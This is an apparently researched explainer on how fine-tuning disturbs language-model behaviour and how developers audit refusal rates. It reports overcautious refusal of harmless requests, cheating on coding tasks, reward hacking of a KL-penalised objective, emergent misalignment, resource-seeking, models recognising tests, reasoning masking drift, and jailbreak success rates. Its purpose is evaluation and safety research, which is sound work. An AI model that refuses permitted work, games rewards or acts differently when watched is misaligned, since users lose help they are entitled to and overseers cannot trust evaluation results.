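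In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to school mathematics problems that had been rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. It then showed both traits on unrelated prompts. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

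The gradient of the supervised loss probably explains this. When the model chooses between Spanish and English, the gradient pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it already gives to Spanish. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The model then has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish, but the instruction has not made the capitals any more probable, so it still learns to use them.

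Tan and colleagues supported this explanation with a model they had first taught to associate the name Bob with Spanish and Alice with capital letters. Instructions that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. Prompts with similar wording that didn't describe the unwanted trait had no effect.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and even answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviours. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, misalignment fell only from 18.8% to 11.5%, but the reduction was much larger at 32 billion parameters. The method also requires a developer to know which trait to describe. Inoculated models may also retain the trait, since Tan and colleagues found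 that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in one.

### Six objectives as training grows

Harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards too. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on ordinary mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity tasks with six objectives:

- supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty
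- inoculation prompting
- conditional training, which marks examples as safe or unsafe with a control token
- direct preference optimization (DPO)
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning

They then tried to get harmful answers with five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective hardly affected how often the attacks worked. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens it made a clear difference, and models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO became vulnerable fastest. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the model trained with inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy and attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time, while the model trained with ORPO reached 60.0% accuracy and attacks on it succeeded 8.7% of the time.

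The methods ranked differently on personality tests, where Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often models agreed with statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. At the largest budgets, agreement rose with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not with ORPO or the KL penalty. It rose with inoculation prompting even though that method protected refusals.

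The comparison has two weaknesses. First, DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe responses as examples to avoid, so they received safety information that plain fine-tuning didn't. Second, the advantage of some objectives disappears in the averages over all training budgets. For mathematics, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty, the worst of the six, against 8.5% with plain fine-tuning and 6.8% with ORPO. On the other three tasks, the objectives were within two points of each other, about the margin of error. A developer can conclude that a short test run may miss later damage, but the ranking of objectives is much less certain.

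### When spread is useful

The coupling that spreads bad behaviour can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026 (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, so the scores were per-example.

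Compared with a model that got the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. It did significantly worse on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

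As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, so it is fairly clear that the benefit came from what the reward favoured rather than from the prompts alone.

Training also had the unwanted effect of increasing refusals in everyday chats, from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model refused more often on the alignment evaluations too (23.9% against 13.2%), which could have inflated its scores. But on prompts that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. A penalty strong enough to keep training from affecting any other behaviour would presumably have prevented these gains as well as the extra refusals, so a developer has to decide which coupled behaviours should stay fixed.

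### What a KL penalty can miss

A KL penalty usually limits the average divergence over prompts, which can stay small even when behaviour changes greatly on a few of them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and training lowers the refusal rate on those prompts from 99% to 1%. The divergence on each of them is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.00045. If the model also starts opening 30% of its answers with a greeting instead of 10%, the average rises by another 0.15, over 300 times as much, so the penalty would do far more to prevent the greetings than to preserve the refusals. Measuring divergence separately on dangerous prompts avoids this, if the developer knows which prompts those are.

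Errors in the reward can defeat the penalty in another way. Suppose that the chance of the reference model writing a response that the reward model overrates by at least $t$ points is $1/t^2$. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then collect a large reward by producing extremely overrated responses slightly more often:

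| Overrated by at least | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | $10^{-16}$ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 |

The reward grows without limit down the table, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, so users see no improvement. If the chance of an error of size $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, a response with probability $10^{-8}$ would be overrated by only 18 points, and making it appear 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.18.

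This describes the best policy under the objective, but a real training run may never sample a response with a probability of $10^{-12}$. A policy that drifts in the right direction could still come across one. Capping the reward removes the problem by preventing any single response from earning thousands of points. Rewards of 0 or 1 for correctness are already capped, unlike those from an unbounded reward model.

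### Separating coarseness from its companions

Theory gives some reason to expect aggregate objectives to disturb other behaviours less than per-example labels do, because they constrain the model less. Every model that satisfies a set of labels also satisfies their totals, so the closest model to the original with the right total is at least as close as the closest one with the right labels. But training has to find that closest model, and the experiments that seem to favour aggregate objectives usually changed the search method as well as the objective, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

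The clearest example is the coin-flipping study by Arabi and colleagues, where training with the witness advantage left general abilities almost intact and training with supervised cross-entropy did not. The table compares this study with other experiments.

| Comparison | What differed | Which did less damage |
|---|---|---|
| Arabi and colleagues: witness advantage or cross-entropy | objective, source of responses, KL penalty, learning rate | witness advantage |
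| Baldelli and colleagues: full distributions or single drawn labels | detail of the target, number of steps | neither consistently |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: GRPO or supervised training | detail of the target, source of responses | GRPO |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: closest or arbitrary digit labels | choice of label | closest labels |
| Chen and colleagues: new or old responses from the model itself | age of the responses, number of passes | new responses |
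| Chen and colleagues: GRPO with or without a KL penalty | KL penalty | mostly equal |
| Peng and colleagues: penalty on each harmful response or on the average | whether safe responses can offset harmful ones | penalty on each response |

None of these comparisons shows that coarser targets by themselves cause less damage. GRPO with a correctness reward is less specific than a written answer because it accepts any correct response, but it still scores each response. Shenfeld and colleagues' digit labels show that detailed targets can be harmless if they are close to what the model already does. Chen and colleagues' comparison of new and old responses comes closest to isolating the effect of on-policy data, because both versions used the same supervised loss and the same correctness filter. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, both methods were on-policy and the coarser objective left more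 harmful responses. That result is a failure to reach the intended goal, and is little evidence about unrelated abilities.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared on-policy training with and without an aggregate term. The term kept the model's mix of languages, the one statistic it measured, from drifting. Similarly, in calibration training, separating the confidence reward from the reasoning preserved accuracy, with both scored per example.

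A direct test would train a model's refusals in four ways. Two versions would use GRPO, one with a reward for matching a label on each prompt and the other with a reward for bringing the overall refusal rate closer to its target. The other two would use supervised training on answers the model did not write, with one set selected to match the labels and the other to match only the overall rate. All four would use the same prompts and KL penalty, and the researchers would compare unrelated abilities at the same final refusal rate. If the two GRPO versions did equally little damage to those abilities, the protection would come from on-policy training. That explanation currently seems more likely, so a developer who has good labels has little reason to discard them just to protect other behaviours.

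## Checking a model trained on an aggregate objective

Nobody can yet reliably predict which behaviours a training run will disturb, so a developer has to measure the trained model's behaviour. The rate that training targeted is a sensible first measurement, because a model that missed its target needs more training regardless of the other results.

### Whether the model met its target

A measured rate is an estimate from a sample. If a model refuses a share $\hat r$ of $n$ independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate is roughly

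$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}.$$

Measuring a 10% rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes $1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 / 0.01^2$, or about 3,460 prompts. With 500 prompts, a measured rate of 9% has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5% to 11.5%. The developer should decide in advance how far from the target is acceptable and pass the model only if the whole interval lies inside that range. If the interval lies entirely outside the range, the model has failed. If it crosses the edge, the test was too small to decide. For a target distribution, Arabi and colleagues report excess total variation, which makes a similar allowance for sampling error.

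The formula doesn't work when the behaviour never appears in the sample. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 30,000 responses is $(1-0.0001)^{30000}$, or 5%. If 30,000 responses contain no misbehaviour, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A smaller sample with no misbehaviour leaves room for a much higher rate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven models refused in all 75 trials, but the confidence interval for their refusal rate extends down to 95.1%, so they might still answer up to about one such request in 20.

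Even that interval is too narrow, because the 75 trials were 15 prompts repeated five times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts. If a model answers each of $N$ prompts $K$ times, and refuses prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

Running each prompt more times reduces only the error from variation among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a developer collects 3,500 responses by running 100 prompts 35 times each. If the model always refuses ten of the prompts and never refuses the others, the repeats add no information, and the margin of error for the refusal rate is 5.9 percentage points instead of the one point it would be with 3,500 independent responses.

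Prompts that resemble each other cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. Betley and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with eight questions. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that such a test has only eight independent observations, however many replies each question gets.

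The test prompts also have to be new. Goh and colleagues trained classifiers to limit how many decisions changed, and the classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the training data but less closely on held-out examples. Test results also become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. If 20 versions all have a true refusal rate of 12% and the developer tests each on a different set of 500 prompts, there is more than a four in five chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 10% or lower. The chosen version then needs a final test on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

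### Who bears the rate

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set were worded almost identically, but the protein was harmless in one, came from a dangerous germ in another, and was a toxin or came from a tightly controlled organism in the third. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

| Model | All prompts | Harmless | Borderline | Most dangerous |
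|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests than Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but far more of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of the 19 models in overall refusals, yet it was the best at separating harmless from dangerous requests. Even the most dangerous prompts described legitimate research, so a high figure in the last column isn't necessarily right. The breakdown shows which users bear the burden of a model's caution, but the developer still has to decide how to distribute that burden.

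A model fails at this stage if it meets its overall target but its rate for one kind of prompt or user is far from what it should be. However, a developer who looks at enough groups will find such a gap by chance. With 40 groups and a 5% significance level, about two will look different even if nothing has changed. When Kaplan compared 40 model configurations with themselves, two showed a "significant" difference on one set of questions.

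The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 40 groups, this means testing each at 0.125% instead of 5%, which requires about 2.7 times as much data for the same margin of error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues for a correction when ranking models as well, since even six models require 15 pairwise comparisons.

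It takes less work to search widely, then retest whatever stands out on new prompts. Kaplan first measured seven dimensions of alignment in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The overall score didn't change, but the scores on two dimensions did, so he wrote new questions for those two. On one of them, self-interest (seeking resources or powers that a task doesn't need), the aligned rate had dropped by about 18 percentage points. On the new questions, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because a group that stands out usually does so partly by luck.

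Each group also needs enough prompts. Anthropic's four models refused every harmless request about making proteins more stable. The published interval for the refusal rate, 94% to 100%, treats the 60 trials as independent, although they came from three prompts. A developer who wants one-percentage-point precision in each of 20 groups needs nearly 70,000 prompts, so it helps to list the groups that matter before testing.

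### Which answers changed

The next check is churn, the share of inputs on which two models disagree. Suppose a model refuses 10% of 1,000 prompts both before and after training. If it refuses the same 100 prompts both times, churn is zero. If the two sets of refusals don't overlap, the two versions disagree on 200 prompts, so churn is 20%. Churn can fall anywhere between these values while the refusal rate stays the same. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) likewise proves that churn between two classifiers can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

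A developer can run both models on a large pool of unlabelled prompts and label only those where the models disagree. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) shows how much labelling this saves when churn is low, meaning the models rarely disagree. If a classifier improves from 90% to 91% accuracy by fixing 1% of cases and changing nothing else, ten labelled disagreements are enough to establish the improvement. If it fixes 10% and breaks 9%, the developer has to label almost 1,000.

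Sampling complicates this check for language models, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the model refused under some combinations and complied under others. A developer should therefore run the reference model twice on the same prompts, and attribute churn to training only if it clearly exceeds the difference between those two runs.

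A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two generations of a small Qwen model 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but 15.3% of the questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse. The threshold for a change was lenient, at two right answers in ten, but 84% of the changed questions moved by at least four. In a similar comparison of two Llama models, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

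Smaller updates usually disturb a model's existing behaviour less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used models to judge search results and measured how often an update made a correct judgement wrong. The rate was 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with one of the prompts tested.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Weidener and colleagues found 23 prompts, 21 of them harmless, that the newer model refused and the older one usually answered. They found none that changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split this lopsided in either direction would be about one in four million. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models in this test looked like standard safety templates, so a filter around the model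 may have changed rather than the model itself.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested on several families of open models whether signals such as a large KL divergence on a prompt can identify broken answers without comparing the answers themselves. No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's own confidence was the best guide to which correct answers had been lost on multiple-choice questions, while measures of divergence helped more often on harder mathematics and on code.

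### Which other behaviours changed

A developer should choose the panel of coupled behaviours before training, because afterwards it is tempting to drop the ones that look bad. The developer can start by comparing the reference model's refusals with its answers. By the side-effect formula, any trait that is more common in the refusals should become rarer when refusals do. The panel should also include behaviours that similar training has disturbed before, and any behaviour whose loss would be serious, even if nobody expects it. It should also include calibration, measured with expected calibration error and a score that also rewards discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

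Refusal of harmful requests is worth measuring even if the training data are harmless. When Kaplan fine-tuned models on *correct* medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning. A harm score can't replace this measurement. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Claude models had low harm scores partly because they often refused, which the scale counts as harmless.

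Both models should answer the same prompts, because this removes the uncertainty about whether one model got harder prompts. For a yes/no behaviour, each prompt adds −1, 0 or +1 to the change in the total. If churn is $c$ and the rate changes by $\delta$, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

If the refusal rate is unchanged and churn is 2%, testing on 1,000 prompts gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. If the two models' refusals were unrelated, a 10% refusal rate would give 18% churn and a margin of 2.6 points, the same as testing the models on different prompts. Using the same grader for both models also cancels much of its bias, unless training has changed the kinds of response that the grader gets wrong.

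A result of "no significant change" can mean that the test was too small. Kaplan's test used only 35 harmful requests, too few to reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so a nine-point fall in Qwen's refusals, measured with reasoning on, could have been due to chance. To avoid this mistake, a developer can use an equivalence test. The developer sets a tolerance, such as three percentage points, and a behaviour passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies within that tolerance. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

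The tolerance can't be zero. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrites a model's safety instructions and rejects any version that raises the rate of unsafe responses. The system rejected a useful change because a technical fault had removed one test item, which raised the measured rate from one unsafe response in 90 to one in 89. But for rare and serious behaviours, a tolerance of several percentage points is far too loose, since it would let a rate of 0.1% rise to 0.5%.

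### Whether the result holds outside the test

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's decision. *perturber* (2026) swapped easily confused words in science questions, and about fifty answers changed for each model while average accuracy stayed almost the same. Changes in how people use a model can also move the average. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a Qwen3 model refused 54% of a set of harmless prompts alone and 82% when an image came with them. The product around the model can also affect whether it refuses. When *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations, the model refused in all 15 runs on its website and in none through the developer interface.

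A developer with access to real conversations can test for some of this before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write one. A grader then counts each kind of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But it was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds.

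The worst prediction was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, which happened 21 times as often as predicted. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times, due to changes in what users asked. That is still a lot for a trained rate, since a 10% target could turn into 4% or 25%. Misbehaviour rates also drifted within a single release, sometimes by more than they changed between releases, so the developer has to keep measuring after launch.

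A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every standard benchmark as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models all did this well above chance, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were better at it than older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction between tests and real conversations in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

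A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it. Kaplan's most test-like questions showed no more or less change than the others. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A developer can check for this effect by giving the model the same requests twice, once in benchmark phrasing and once inside replayed conversations. If the refusal rates differ by more than ordinary rewording would explain, the benchmark figure doesn't reliably show what users will see.

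A change can be even harder to detect when the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to the self-interest questions were within three percentage points of those from a model trained only on correct advice, so it would have passed an equivalence test. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a developer should test every reasoning setting that users will get.

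### A worked audit

Suppose an assistant refuses 14% of requests, largely because it turns away harmless ones that sound alarming. Its developer trains it with one reward for bringing the overall refusal rate to 10% and another for refusing at least 95% of harmful prompts. Before training, the developer decides to accept an overall rate between 9% and 11% and a drop of at most three percentage points in the refusal rate on harmful prompts. After training, the original and trained versions both answer 10,000 new prompts from recent traffic. The results below are invented.

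| Prompts | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 576 (96.0%) | 573 (95.5%) |
| Harmless but alarming | 1,400 | 644 (46.0%) | 325 (23.2%) |
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 180 (2.3%) | 102 (1.3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,400 (14.0%) | 1,000 (10.0%) |

The overall number passes, with a 95% interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. The breakdown also passes, since nearly all the lost refusals were for harmless prompts and the 90% interval for the change in refusals of harmful prompts is −2.2 to +1.2 points.

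Then the developer looks at churn. The two versions disagree on 39 of the 600 harmful prompts, while two runs of the old version disagree on only 14. The new version answers 21 prompts that the old one refused and refuses 18 that the old one answered. Fifteen of the 21 are requests for poisons or weapons presented as schoolwork or fiction, and most of the 18 are requests for crude insults.

The test set contains 40 disguised requests of this kind. The old version refuses 38 of them and the new one refuses 23. Nobody had listed these requests as a group beforehand, so the developer writes 200 more to check whether the drop is due to chance. The old version refuses 94% of the new requests and the new version refuses 60%, so the new version fails the audit. The reward had constrained only the average refusal rate across harmful prompts, so refusing more requests for insults made up for answering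 more questions about poisons.

The developer runs the remaining checks anyway, to find out what else needs fixing. General knowledge and calibration stay within their tolerances. But with reasoning off, the new version refuses 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for the old one. The developer labels a set of disguised requests, adds a reward for refusing each of them, and includes responses without reasoning in the next round of training. The next audit will need new prompts, because these have influenced how the model is trained.
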